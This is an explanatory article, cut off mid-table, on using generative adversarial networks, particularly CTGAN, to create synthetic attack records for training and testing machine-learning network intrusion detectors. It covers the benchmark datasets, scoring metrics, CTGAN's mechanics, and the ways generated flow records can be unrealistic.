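# Testing machine-learning intrusion detectors with attack records made by generative adversarial networks

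## Intrusion detectors, attack datasets and the reasons for generating attacks

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a network or a computer and raises an alert when activity looks malicious. The idea dates from the early 1980s. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Liu, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to James Anderson and credits Dorothy Denning with one of the first functional models. Many systems rely on signatures, which are stored patterns of attacks that analysts have already studied, so they miss attacks that have no stored pattern. Detectors based on machine learning instead learn to separate harmless from hostile traffic by training on many labelled records of both.

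Harmless traffic is easy to record in bulk. Attacks are scarcer, and some of the most damaging kinds hardly appear in public datasets. Researchers have therefore turned to generative models, which learn the statistical patterns of recorded attacks and produce similar records. Researchers now use these generated records both to train detectors and to test them. The test results are hard to interpret, because when a detector misses a generated attack, the detector may be weak, the record may describe traffic no attacker could send, or the score may be misleading.

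### From packets to an alert

Computers on a network exchange data in packets. For most learned detectors, a separate program first groups these packets into flows, one for each conversation between two machines, and summarises each flow as a row of numbers, which the detector uses instead of the packets. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* page describes a widely used program of this kind, CICFlowMeter. The program treats the direction of a flow's first packet as forward. A flow over TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, normally ends when the machines close the connection. UDP has no formal closing step, so a UDP flow ends after a timeout, such as 600 seconds. The program then computes more than 80 statistics for each flow, including its duration, the number of packets and bytes sent each way, and the time between packets.

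The row that results is a flow record. Here is a real one, cut down to six fields and a label, from a sample on fkie-cad's *cic ids2017* page, part of an online catalogue of intrusion datasets:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Destination port | 80 (web traffic) |
| Duration | 5.19 seconds |
| Forward packets | 7 |
| Backward packets | 7 |
| Forward bytes | 1,022 |
| Backward bytes | 2,321 |
| Label | Web attack, brute force |

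This record came from a program trying one password after another on a web server's login page. A harmless web visit from the same sample lasted 0.26 seconds, with four packets each way, 207 bytes out and 1,709 bytes back. Neither record contains a password or any page content, so the detector has to tell the two apart from the statistics alone.

The statistics also depend on one another. In the full brute-force record, the mean size of a forward packet is 146 bytes (1,022 bytes divided by 7 packets), which lies between the smallest packet (0 bytes) and the largest (372 bytes). Researchers call such relations domain constraints. Every real record satisfies them because one program computes all its fields from the same packets. A generated record is not computed from packets, so it may violate these constraints.

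The detector is a classifier, for instance a random forest (many decision trees that vote) or a neural network. It gives each record a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious flows. An operator chooses a threshold, and every flow that scores above it raises an alert. If the brute-force record scores 0.7 and the threshold is 0.9, the detector misses the attack. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch it, but would also raise more alerts on harmless flows. The share of harmless flows that raise an alert is the false positive rate.

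One way to choose the threshold is from the false alarm rate one can tolerate. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, sets it at the 99th percentile of the classifier's scores on benign flows that were not used in training or in the final test. About 1% of benign flows should then raise an alert. Even this is a lot on a busy network, where a million benign flows a day would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

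### Scoring a detector

Suppose that a detector sorts 1,000 test records into three classes, with these results:

| True class | Labelled benign | Labelled denial of service | Labelled brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (900) | 888 | 10 | 2 |
| Denial of service (90) | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Brute force (10) | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Accuracy, the share of records with the right label, is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. Yet eight of the ten brute-force attacks got through. Recall is the measure that registers this: of the true members of a class, it gives the share that the detector labels correctly, here 2 out of 10, or 0.20. Precision looks at the same table from the other side. The detector labelled four records as brute force and was right about two of them, so its precision for that class is 0.50. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean,

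$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which comes to 0.29 for brute force. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector cannot make up for poor recall with high precision. The F1 scores for the benign and denial-of-service classes are 0.99 and 0.95.

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the per-class F1 scores, here 0.74. It gives the class of ten brute-force records the same weight as the class of 900 benign ones, so researchers who care about rare attacks prefer it to accuracy.

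Another measure is the share of attacks, regardless of kind, that raise an alert at a false positive rate fixed in advance. Suppose that the same detector also gives each flow a single suspicion score, and that 9 of the 900 benign flows (1%) score above its alert threshold. If all 90 denial-of-service flows and one brute-force flow also score above it, detection is 91% overall and 10% for brute force. Zaro prefers this measure to the area under the ROC curve, a common summary that averages over all thresholds. That average includes thresholds no operator would use, so it can be high even when detection at a realistic false positive rate is low.

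Some of these numbers depend on the mix of records in the test as well as on the detector. Suppose someone adds 90 more brute-force records to the example, and the detector again catches one in five. Recall stays at 0.20, but accuracy drops from 98% to about 92% and precision for brute force rises from 0.50 to 0.91, even though the detector has not changed. This matters for any test whose author can make as many attacks of one kind as they like.

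### The benchmark datasets

Researchers usually use public datasets instead of recording their own attacks. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Intrusion Detection Systems*, a survey by Alauthman, Aslam and colleagues (2026), reports that a handful of these datasets dominate work with generative models. The dominant datasets all come from staged traffic.

The oldest dataset still in common use is NSL-KDD. Its records go back to a 1998 American evaluation programme in which, according to OpenML, MIT's Lincoln Labs ran a simulated US Air Force network for nine weeks and attacked it. Seven weeks of that traffic became about five million connection records for a 1999 contest. Many of the records were duplicates, which biased classifiers towards the most common attacks and inflated the scores of those that did well on them. The University of New Brunswick (UNB) in Canada distributed NSL-KDD as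 a version without the duplicates. Its makers also found that all 21 classifiers they trained got about 98% of the old training records right, so they resampled the data to favour the harder ones. NSL-KDD has 125,973 training and 22,544 test records with 41 features each, according to *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity* (2026).

The attacks in NSL-KDD fall into four families: denial of service, probing, remote-to-local (an outsider gains access to a machine) and user-to-root (an ordinary user gains full control of it). The last two are rare and usually more harmful. UNB itself acknowledges that the data may not represent real networks well, and fkie-cad advises using the data "with reservations, if at all".

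CIC-IDS2017, the source of the brute-force record above, is newer and much larger. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* page describes five days of traffic in July 2017. Software imitated the habits of 25 users to produce the benign traffic, while the researchers ran attack tools at set times from Tuesday to Friday. They then labelled the flows by time, address, port and protocol. *Domain Knowledge Aided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Intrusion Detection and Response* (2019) reports that the dataset contains 2,830,743 records, of which 2,273,097 are benign.

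The number of records varies widely between attack types. Hulk, a denial-of-service tool, accounts for about 8% of all records in the breakdown in *Data-Driven Network Intrusion Detection* (2020). The dataset has only 36 flows of infiltration (an attacker working from inside the network after a user opens a malicious file), 21 of SQL injection (malicious database commands entered into a web form) and 11 of Heartbleed, an attack that reads a server's memory through a flaw in its encryption software. It also has errors in how its flows were built and labelled, and other researchers have released corrected versions. The version Zaro used had only 104 distinct web-attack flows left after cleaning.

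With counts this low, one can learn very little from even a careful test. *A Novel Hierarchical Intrusion Detection System* (2018) used 24 of the 36 infiltration flows for training and 6 for testing, so each missed flow lowers the detection rate by almost 17 percentage points. Zaro left out infiltration and Heartbleed because they had too few records to evaluate. This shortage is the practical reason for generating attacks, though generated records add no new observations of what attackers do and can only reflect what the generator learned from the few real records it had.

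UNSW-NB15 comes from a laboratory at UNSW Canberra, which used a commercial traffic generator to produce a mixture of ordinary activity and synthetic attacks. It has 2,540,044 records, nine types of attack and 49 features, counting the label. Its makers also set aside a smaller portion, divided into a training set of 175,341 records and a test set of 82,332. *Machine learning-based network intrusion detection for big and imbalanced data* (2024) gives 93,000 benign records in that portion, or 36%. The imbalance that matters in this dataset is between the attack types, and researchers often generate extra records for scarce ones such as worms and shellcode (small pieces of code that an attacker injects into a running program).

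Edge-IIoTset covers industrial sensors and the devices that connect them. According to *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs* (2023), its makers built a seven-layer physical testbed and recorded more than 20 million instances. Most researchers use one of two extracts, which have 157,800 and 2,219,201 rows. The columns are 61 protocol fields, such as the topic of a sensor's message, rather than flow statistics like those in the table above. The dataset has fourteen attack classes. Of those that Galal (2026) lists in *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, the two scarcest are operating-system fingerprinting, with 1,001 rows, and man-in-the-middle attacks, with 1,229.

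Galal also found that the two extracts record an absent protocol field as "0" in the files for normal traffic and "0.0" in the files for attacks. The preparation recipe that comes with the dataset treats these as different categories, so a classifier can use the difference to tell the labels apart and score perfectly without learning anything about attacks. A generator trained on such columns could reproduce the same difference.

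### Generative adversarial networks

Researchers had ways to make extra attack records before neural generators. The best-known method, SMOTE, places a new record somewhere on the straight line between two similar records of the same class. Lara-Gutierrez, Fernandez-Gago and Onieva object in *Adversarial Red Teaming and Imbalance Correction in Heterogeneous NIDS* that attacks form separate clusters, so a point between two clusters may describe traffic that no protocol allows.

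A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns the distribution of the records instead of interpolating between them. It consists of two neural networks. The generator, *G*, takes a list of random numbers, *z*, and turns it into a record. The discriminator, *D*, takes a record, *x*, and estimates the probability that it is real. The two train against each other on the objective

$$\min_G \max_D \; \big(L_{\text{real}} + L_{\text{gen}}\big), \quad L_{\text{real}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big], \quad L_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

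The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average, the first over real records and the second over generated ones. If the discriminator gives the real brute-force record a 0.9 probability of being real, that record contributes log 0.9, or about −0.11. A generated record given a probability of 0.2 contributes log(1 − 0.2), or about −0.22. Both terms reach their maximum of zero when *D* gives every real record a probability of 1 and every generated record a probability of 0. Training adjusts *D* to raise the total and *G* to lower it, which *G* can do only by producing records that *D* rates as more likely to be real. Ideally, the generated records end up with the same distribution as the real ones, and *D* can then do no better than give every record a probability of 0.5.

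In practice the contest is unstable. A common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator settles on a few convincing records and repeats them with slight changes. The Wasserstein variant is the usual remedy. Its second network, the critic, gives each record an unrestricted score in place of a probability, and training widens the gap between the average scores of real and generated records while the generator narrows it. If the critic's score cannot change too steeply from one record to the next, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance: the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. This distance gives the generator a useful direction even when real and generated records hardly overlap. A gradient penalty enforces the limit on steepness. It adds the term

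$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert \nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x}) \rVert_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

to the critic's loss, where the points *x̂* lie on lines between real and generated records and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The term grows as the slope at those points departs from 1.

A conditional GAN also gives both networks the class label, so a user can request records of one class, such as brute-force attacks. The conditional tabular GAN, CTGAN, adapts this to tables that mix numbers and categories. None of these objectives contains a term for whether an attack would work. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sample may look realistic and still be functionally impossible.

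### Three uses of generated attacks

Researchers use a generator's output for different purposes and do not always distinguish between them. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues put generated attacks and altered attacks in one category, for "testing and hardening". Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues describe tests as adversarial where the generator has learned from recorded traffic rather than from the detector under test. The purposes are clearer when described by what happens to the brute-force record in each case.

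A researcher may generate a thousand brute-force attack records and add them to the training data. To find out whether the detector then catches more real brute-force attacks, the researcher must test it on real attacks that neither the detector nor the generator was trained on. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues also ask researchers to test the same detector with and without the extra records, and to compare the results with those of conventional remedies for class imbalance. Without that comparison, a researcher could credit the GAN with an improvement it did not cause.

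Testers can also use the same thousand records to stress-test a trained detector, without retraining it afterwards. If the records are realistic, the test can show how the detector handles variations on a known attack or an unusual mix of attacks. If the detector labels a generated brute-force record benign, it may have missed an attack, or the generator may have produced a record so close to benign traffic that the label is correct. The test alone cannot show which happened. A generator that has seen only known attacks also has no evident way to produce records that represent an unknown one.

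The researcher may instead start from the recorded attack and alter it until one particular detector misses it. The result, called an adversarial example, is used to test how easily an attacker could evade that detector. This depends on what the attacker can change and what he or she knows about the detector. The password-guessing program could change the duration by pausing longer between attempts, and the forward bytes by padding its requests. It has much less control over the 2,321 bytes that the server sends back. The feature space, the table of numbers that the detector reads, also differs from the problem space of actual packets and programs. Changing a number in the table is easy, but the change is a threat only if some sequence of packets produces the altered row and still guesses passwords.

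The records must meet different requirements for each of these purposes. *Synthetic flow-based cryptomining attack generation through Generative Adversarial Networks* aims to generate data good enough to replace real traffic in training, and contrasts this with earlier work that aimed to fool a detector. It argues that even "very clumsy synthetic samples" can fool a detector if they get right the few features that the detector relies on. A high evasion rate is therefore not evidence that the generated records are realistic, and it may be easiest to achieve with unrealistic records.

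## How CTGAN produces an attack record

Xu, Skoularidou and colleagues designed CTGAN for tables in general and described it in *Modeling Tabular data using Conditional GAN* (2019). Intrusion researchers later applied it to flow records. DataCebo, a company that grew out of an MIT synthetic-data project, maintains the code and released a new version in October 2026. The company recommends running CTGAN through its larger library, the Synthetic Data Vault (SDV), which also prepares the table.

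The paper addresses two difficulties that ordinary GANs have with tables. One is that the values in a numeric column often form several peaks. Flow durations, for example, may cluster at a fraction of a second for quick web requests and at several seconds for connections that a program keeps open. An ordinary GAN tends to blur the peaks together or reproduce only some of them. Of the 123 numeric columns in the paper's eight real datasets, 57 had more than one peak.

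The other difficulty is that some categories can be much larger than others. NSL-KDD's training set has 52 user-to-root attacks among 125,973 records, so a random batch of 500 records contains 0.2 of them on average. Training would barely penalize a generator that never produced such an attack, because the discriminator would rarely have a real one to compare with.

CTGAN deals with the peaks by changing how it encodes numbers, and with the rare categories by changing which records it trains on.

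### Encoding a flow duration

Neural networks work best with numbers in a small range, such as −1 to 1. The simplest way to put a column in that range is to rescale it so that its minimum becomes −1 and its maximum becomes 1. If the shortest flow in a table lasts close to zero seconds and the longest lasts 120, the 5.19 seconds of the brute-force record described earlier become −0.91, and the 0.26 seconds of the harmless web visit become −0.996. Most short flows end up very close to −1, and an error of 0.01 in the generator's output changes the duration by 0.6 seconds, which is more than twice the length of the harmless visit.

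CTGAN instead describes each peak separately, a method that the paper calls mode-specific normalisation ("mode" here means a peak). It first fits a Gaussian mixture to the column, which is a weighted sum of bell curves:

$$p(c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \mathcal{N}(c;\, \eta_k, \phi_k).$$

Here *c* is a value in the column, and the *k*-th bell curve, or component, has weight *w*, mean *η* and standard deviation *φ*. The fitting procedure also estimates how many components the column needs. For each value, CTGAN then works out how likely it is that the value came from each component, and picks one component at random with those probabilities. The encoded value consists of a one-hot label (a 1 for the chosen component and 0 for the others) and an offset from that component's mean:

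$$\alpha = \frac{c - \eta_k}{4\phi_k}.$$

Dividing by four standard deviations puts nearly every value between −1 and 1.

As an illustration, suppose that the mixture for flow duration has three components. The brute-force record's 5.19 seconds give these figures:

| Component | Weight | Mean | Standard deviation | Weight × density at 5.19 s | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.3 s | 0.2 s | about 0 | about 0% |
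| 2 | 0.25 | 5.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.1646 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 20 s | 10 s | 0.0020 | 1.2% |

CTGAN will almost certainly pick component 2. The offset is then (5.19 − 5.5) / (4 × 0.5) = −0.155, and the encoded duration is (−0.155; 0, 1, 0). To decode it, the software multiplies the offset by 2 and adds 5.5, which gives 5.19 again. In about one case in eighty, CTGAN would pick component 3 and encode the same duration as (−0.370; 0, 0, 1). The harmless visit belongs to component 1, with an offset of −0.05, so the two flows that min-max scaling pushed close together now have different component labels.

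However, the mixture describes the whole column, not each class separately. In the current software, SDV's *ClusterBasedNormalizer* performs this step with at most ten components by default, and each component must have a weight of at least 0.005. If all 52 user-to-root attacks had a characteristic duration that no other traffic shared, their cluster would have a weight of about 0.0004, too small for its own component. CTGAN would have to encode these durations as offsets from a component that mostly describes other traffic, which would make small differences between the attacks hard to learn.

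CTGAN encodes categorical columns as one-hot vectors, without a mixture, so the class "user-to-root" in a five-class table becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). It then joins the encodings of all the columns end to end to form a row. The generator produces rows in the same format, and the software decodes them into durations, byte counts and categories.

By default, SDV's *CTGANSynthesizer* keeps each generated number within the range of the real column, so a generated attack cannot last longer or send more bytes than any flow in the training table. It may still combine values in a way that no recorded flow did, but a tester cannot use CTGAN with this setting to generate a flood twice as large as any on record and see how a detector copes with it.

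### Asking for a category

CTGAN's generator takes a list of random numbers, 128 by default, and a conditional vector that specifies one category the row should have.

The conditional vector has a position for every category of every categorical column. Only the requested category gets a 1. Take a table with two such columns, the protocol (TCP, UDP or ICMP) and the class (normal, denial of service, probe, remote-to-local or user-to-root). The request for a user-to-root attack is

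$$(0,\,0,\,0 \;\mid\; 0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,1).$$

The first three positions are all zero because the request does not specify a protocol. The generator has to learn from the data which protocols go with such attacks.

Nothing in the structure of the network forces it to honour the request, so training adds a penalty when it does not. The generator gives each class a probability, and the penalty is the cross-entropy, which for a single request comes to

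$$H = -\log p_{\text{requested}}.$$

If the requested class is "user-to-root" and the generator gives it a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61. At a probability of 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.11.

This penalty applies only to the column in the request. A generator could reduce it to zero by writing "user-to-root" in the class column and filling the rest of the row with the statistics of a harmless connection. The critic, the network that scores how real each row looks, trains the generator to make the remaining columns fit the label. CTGAN gives the critic the conditional vector with each row and chooses real rows that match the requests, so the critic can compare generated user-to-root rows with real ones.

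### Drawing rare classes more often

The requests themselves need a rule. If CTGAN picked them in proportion to the raw data, it would request a user-to-root attack about four times in ten thousand. If it gave each class the same chance, it would distort the data heavily. Xu and colleagues chose a compromise that they call training-by-sampling. For each row in the batch, CTGAN first picks one of the categorical columns, all with equal probability. It then picks a category in that column with a probability proportional to the logarithm of its count:

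$$P(k) = \frac{\log n_k}{\sum_j \log n_j}.$$

The class counts for NSL-KDD appear in *A hybrid machine learning method for increasing the performance of network intrusion detection systems*, and they add up to the 125,973 training records mentioned earlier. With natural logarithms, the calculation is as follows (any other base would give the same probabilities):

| Class | Training records | Share of records | Logarithm | Chance when CTGAN picks the class column |
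|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67,343 | 53.46% | 11.118 | 26.4% |
| Denial of service | 45,927 | 36.46% | 10.735 | 25.5% |
| Probe | 11,656 | 9.25% | 9.364 | 22.3% |
| Remote-to-local | 995 | 0.79% | 6.903 | 16.4% |
| User-to-root | 52 | 0.04% | 3.951 | 9.4% |
| Total | 125,973 | 100% | 42.07 | 100% |

The chance of drawing a user-to-root attack rises from 0.04%, its share of the raw data, to 9.4%. The chance of drawing normal traffic falls from more than half to about a quarter.

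The 9.4% applies only when CTGAN has picked the class column. If the table has four categorical columns (protocol, service, connection status and class), a batch of 500 contains on average 500 × ¼ × 0.094, or about 12, requests for user-to-root attacks. With random sampling, one such record would appear in every five batches on average. For each request, CTGAN draws a real record of that class.

But the table has only 52 user-to-root records. One pass through a table of this size, called an epoch, takes 251 batches, so CTGAN draws each of these records about 57 times per epoch through the class column alone. It draws each normal record that way about once every eight epochs. Over 300 epochs, SDV's default, the critic receives each user-to-root record about 17,000 times.

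The repetition gives the class more weight in the generator's training, as intended, but adds no information about the attack. If none of the 52 records shows what happens when the attacker works more slowly or exploits a different program, repeating them 17,000 times will not show it either. The generated rows will still vary. Some of the variation comes from the random input, which produces values between and around the recorded ones, and some may come from patterns the generator learned from the other classes, since the same network produces all five. These patterns can help, for instance if user-to-root attacks share the general shape of other login sessions, but they can also produce a row that combines features of an attack and an ordinary session and is labelled as an attack.

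In *A Conditional Tabular GAN-Enhanced Intrusion Detection System for Rare Attacks in IoT*, Menssouri and Amhoud (2025) used CTGAN on two rare web attacks. They stopped at 1,000 generated records because, they warn, growing a class from, say, 30 records to 100,000 can introduce redundant or unrealistic ones. They then removed records whose nearest neighbours mostly belonged to another class. This may remove some of the half-and-half rows, but it would also remove a genuine attack that resembles normal traffic.

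The logarithm accounts only for class size, but a large class can be harder to imitate than a small one. *Adaptive CTGAN* (Krishna Naik, 2026) therefore adjusts the sampling during training according to how difficult each class proves. It also replaces the fixed labels in the conditional vector with learned ones that can represent similarities between attacks. Classifiers trained on the resulting records had higher F1 scores on CIC-IDS2017 than those trained on records from standard CTGAN. This version still has the same number of real attacks to learn from.

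### The critic and the training loop

CTGAN uses the Wasserstein critic with a gradient penalty, as introduced above, and adds packing. The critic scores rows in packs of ten instead of one at a time, so a batch of 500 rows becomes 50 packs. Packing is meant to prevent mode collapse. A single generated record may be convincing, but ten near-copies of it in one pack look unlike ten real records, and the critic can learn to give such packs a low score.

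The critic *C* and the generator *G* each have their own loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}[C(\text{generated})] - \mathbb{E}[C(\text{real})] + \text{gradient penalty},$$

$$L_G = -\,\mathbb{E}[C(\text{generated})] + \mathbb{E}[H].$$

These are the Wasserstein losses described earlier, except that the generator's now includes *H*, the penalty for ignoring a request.

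Training works by measuring how a tiny change in the generator would change the loss, but a choice between categories cannot change by tiny amounts, since a row is either TCP or UDP. CTGAN therefore uses a function called Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the generator's scores for the categories and turns the result into numbers close to a one-hot label, such as (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). These numbers imitate a random choice but still respond smoothly to small changes in the generator.

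The published code of canonical_sets, a package that contains a modified CTGAN, shows the order of the steps. In outline, with SDV's default settings, training runs like this:

```
fit a Gaussian mixture to each numeric column
encode every row of the table

repeat for 300 epochs:
    repeat for each batch:

        # update the critic
        do 500 times:
            pick a categorical column (all equally likely)
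            pick a category in it, in proportion to log(count)
            write the conditional vector for that category
            draw a real row that has the category
        generate 500 rows from random numbers and the vectors
        group the real and the generated rows into packs of 10
        adjust the critic to lower L_C

        # update the generator
        draw 500 new conditional vectors and new random numbers
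        generate 500 rows and group them into packs of 10
        adjust the generator to lower L_G
```

The generator never receives a real row as input. It learns about attacks only from the critic's scores and from the category counts used to choose which category value each generated row should contain. CTGAN's training doesn't use the detector under test, so the generator isn't rewarded for evading it.

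### Requesting rows of one attack class

Putting the same conditional vector into the trained generator 1,000 times is an unreliable way to get 1,000 user-to-root attacks, although the vector seems to be meant for such requests. The documentation of canonical_sets says only that a request will "increase the probability" of the category.

Requesting a category may only slightly increase its share of the output. *Conditional sampling and cross-entropy loss*, a bug report on the CTGAN code by AndresAlgaba, describes a model whose penalty fell almost to zero during training, so the generator was following its requests. But when the user requested a category from the finished model, the output contained hardly more of it than without a request. The user traced part of the problem to a programming error that marked the wrong position in the vector, and part to a layer of the generator that was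 still running in its training setting. In the meantime, a maintainer suggested generating rows without a request and discarding those of the wrong class.

SDV works this way now. SDV's *Single Table Conditional Sampling* calls it reject sampling and uses it for all its neural generators:

```
request n rows with class = "user-to-root":
    kept = empty table
    repeat until kept has n rows or the attempts run out:
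        generate a batch of rows, of any class
        decode the batch
        add to kept the rows whose class is "user-to-root"
    return kept
```

Every returned row has the right label, but a generator that reproduces NSL-KDD's class proportions has to produce about 2.4 million rows to get 1,000 user-to-root attacks. SDV stops after 100 attempts per batch unless the user raises the limit, and 100 attempts of 1,000 rows each would yield about 41 such attacks. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a separate generator on each rare class.

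If a tester uses the conditional vector, drops the generated class column and labels every row "user-to-root", some of the rows may be normal traffic. The test would then count the detector's correct answers on the normal rows as misses. Reject sampling prevents this mistake, but the generator also produces the class column, so a row labelled "user-to-root" may still lack the other properties of such an attack.

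### The original benchmark

Xu and colleagues compared CTGAN with other generators on seven simulated datasets, whose true distributions they knew, and eight real ones. For the real datasets, they trained classifiers only on generated records and tested them on real records, a procedure known as "train on synthetic, test on real". One of the eight came from the 1999 contest data that NSL-KDD is based on, so CTGAN was tested on intrusion records from the start. Another contained credit card transactions, very few of them fraudulent.

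The scores below are F1, or macro F1 for the intrusion data. The average covers the seven datasets with a classification task. TVAE is a second generator from the same paper. It is built on an autoencoder, a network that compresses rows and reconstructs them. The Bayesian network is an older statistical model that describes how each column depends on another.

| Classifier trained on | Intrusion | Credit card fraud | Average of seven |
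|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.862 | 0.720 | 0.743 |
| CTGAN records | 0.528 | 0.672 | 0.469 |
| TVAE records | 0.511 | 0.098 | 0.519 |
| Bayesian network records | 0.384 | 0.409 | 0.382 |

CTGAN beat this Bayesian network on seven of the eight real datasets, which earlier GANs had failed to do. TVAE had a better average score than CTGAN, but only because of two datasets of handwritten digits that the researchers had converted into tables. On credit card fraud, where one class is very rare, CTGAN scored close to the real data and TVAE nearly failed.

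Xu and colleagues removed parts of CTGAN one at a time. Replacing mode-specific normalisation with min-max scaling lowered scores by about 26 percentage points. Removing training-by-sampling reduced the F1 score on the fraud data to zero. Packing made little difference when CTGAN used the Wasserstein critic.

These are good results for 2019, and they explain why researchers working with rare attacks took up CTGAN. Newer generators based on diffusion, which builds records by gradually removing noise, have since overtaken it on general measures of statistical similarity. But in the intrusion column, a classifier trained on CTGAN's records had a macro F1 score more than a third lower than one trained on real records, and the data were closely related to those that many later intrusion studies use. The benchmark also tested only whether generated records could replace real ones in training, not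 whether individual records were possible.

### Order in time and links between flows

CTGAN generates each row independently, but the records in a real attack are usually related. A password-guessing program, for example, opens one connection after another from the same machine, often at regular intervals, and this regularity is a large part of what makes it detectable. CTGAN can learn to imitate one of those connections but cannot arrange fifty of them into a burst.

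*STAN* (2020), which presents a traffic generator designed to model time, also reports that the GANs it uses for comparison capture dependence between the fields of a record but not dependence over time.

The best measurements come from payment fraud. Fraudsters make payments in bursts, so a short gap between payments tends to follow another short gap. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (Sajja, 2026) measured how far this pattern in CTGAN's records differed from the real one, then divided the result by the difference between two random halves of the real data, so a perfect copy would score about 1. CTGAN scored 40.5. The problem was much less visible in a conventional test, where a classifier trained on CTGAN's records had an area under the ROC curve of 0.798, compared with 0.903 for one trained on real records.

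Sajja also offers proofs that no generator working row by row could reproduce such patterns. This claim is too strong for devices that several accounts share.

A device that many accounts share in the training data is a common value in its column, and a generator that copies the column well will produce it often. The generated records lose the coordination between rows, such as which accounts used the device within the same hour.

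Sajja says the argument should also apply to CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, but did not test it on either dataset. Intrusion research can lose even more timing information, because researchers often delete the time column before training, as Menssouri and Amhoud did.

A detector that reads one flow record at a time does not use the order of the records, so a burst of connections missing from the generated table does not affect it directly. But some columns summarise other flows. One column in NSL-KDD counts the connections to the same machine in the previous two seconds. A generated row can have the value 200 in that column when the other 199 connections are not in the table. A detector that reads sequences of flows needs those connections, so CTGAN's rows cannot meaningfully test it.

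### Arithmetic between columns

Some domain constraints are exact equations. Zaro checked eight in data from CICFlowMeter, and all held for every unaltered test flow. One is that bytes per second equal total bytes divided by duration. For the brute-force record, this is (1,022 + 2,321) / 5.19, or 644 bytes per second.

CTGAN generates the duration, forward bytes, backward bytes and byte rate as separate outputs, without calculating the rate from the other three. It might return a duration of 5.0 seconds, 1,000 forward bytes, 2,300 backward bytes and a rate of 640 bytes per second, when the correct rate is 660. This 3% error gives the critic little basis for scoring the row much lower, because the row is close to many real ones. Continuous values generated separately will almost never satisfy an exact equation by chance.

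Inequalities are easier to satisfy, but CTGAN still breaks them often. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) used six datasets with known rules, such as that a patient's maximum haemoglobin level must exceed the minimum. For CTGAN, the share of generated rows that broke at least one rule ranged from 3.1% on a dataset of web addresses to 99.9% on a medical one, and was above 40% on three of the other four. These figures do not carry over directly to network flows, because none of the datasets contained them and a dataset with more rules gives each row more chances to fail. Still, the results make it unwise to assume that generated flow records are consistent.

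The same experiment shows why such errors can go unnoticed. Stoian and colleagues built a version of CTGAN that never breaks the rules and trained classifiers on the output of both versions. The average F1 score was 0.517 with ordinary CTGAN and 0.516 with the corrected version, so the score did not reveal that many of the ordinary version's rows were impossible.

*Architectural Selection Framework for Synthetic Network Traffic* (2024) reports an accuracy of about 95% for CTGAN's records on CIC-IDS2017 and rates them as highly useful. It also concludes that current measures do not capture logical relations between fields, such as a login flag that should be 1 only when the protocol is TCP. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (2025) reports high rates of rule violations across several traffic generators, and those built for networks had no clear advantage over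 general ones.

People can now run CTGAN through SDV, which lets them declare constraints and can discard the rows that violate them. *Synthetic Network Packet Generation through Statistical Learning and Genetic Algorithms* (2026) states that existing generators have no mechanism for rejecting records that break physical limits, which is too strong for CTGAN used this way. Researchers can also recalculate dependent columns after generation, but both methods require someone to know each rule and write it down.

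In a stress test, a small error such as a rate that is 3% off may not change the detector's output. But a record whose minimum packet size is above its mean, or one with backward bytes but no backward packets, is unlike anything in the detector's training data, so the detector's output on it is little evidence of how it would handle an attack.

### Whether any packets could produce the row

A row can describe traffic that could not occur even when its totals, means and rates are consistent with each other. One example is a TCP flow with seven forward packets, 1,022 forward bytes and no backward packets. A TCP client normally cannot send data until the server has answered its request to connect, so a complete recording of the flow would contain at least one backward packet.

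Other rows describe traffic that could occur but could not be the attack named in the label. A flow with no forward bytes is ordinary, for example when a client connects and immediately closes the connection. If CTGAN labels such a flow "SQL injection", the label is wrong, because the attacker has to send malicious database commands and this flow contains no data from the client. Catching the error requires knowing how the attack works, because no rule about packet sizes or rates would flag it. In less obvious cases, someone would have to build the packets, send them to a vulnerable server and see whether the attack succeeds.

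## A generated copy of NSL-KDD and how its realism was checked

In *DRL-GAN*, Strickland, Saha and colleagues (2023) made four artificial versions of NSL-KDD for training a detector. They also measured how closely each version resembled the real data, and their scores show how easily such measurements can mislead.

The researchers used two generators from SDV, CTGAN and CopulaGAN. CopulaGAN is a variant of CTGAN that first reshapes each numeric column into something closer to a bell curve, so that the network has simpler distributions to learn. The researchers removed one column that was zero in every record, which left 40 features and the class. They trained both generators on the training records for 100 epochs, a third of SDV's default, and updated the critic five times for each generator update.

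The researchers then used each trained generator to produce two datasets. The first has 200,000 records generated without requesting any class, so the classes appear in roughly their original proportions. The second has 20,000 records of each of the five classes, collected by rejection sampling. At the rate worked out earlier, collecting 20,000 user-to-root attacks would require generating about 48 million rows.

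The researchers scored the datasets in several ways, with higher scores meaning a closer resemblance:

| Generated dataset | Discrete columns | Numeric columns | Real-versus-generated test |
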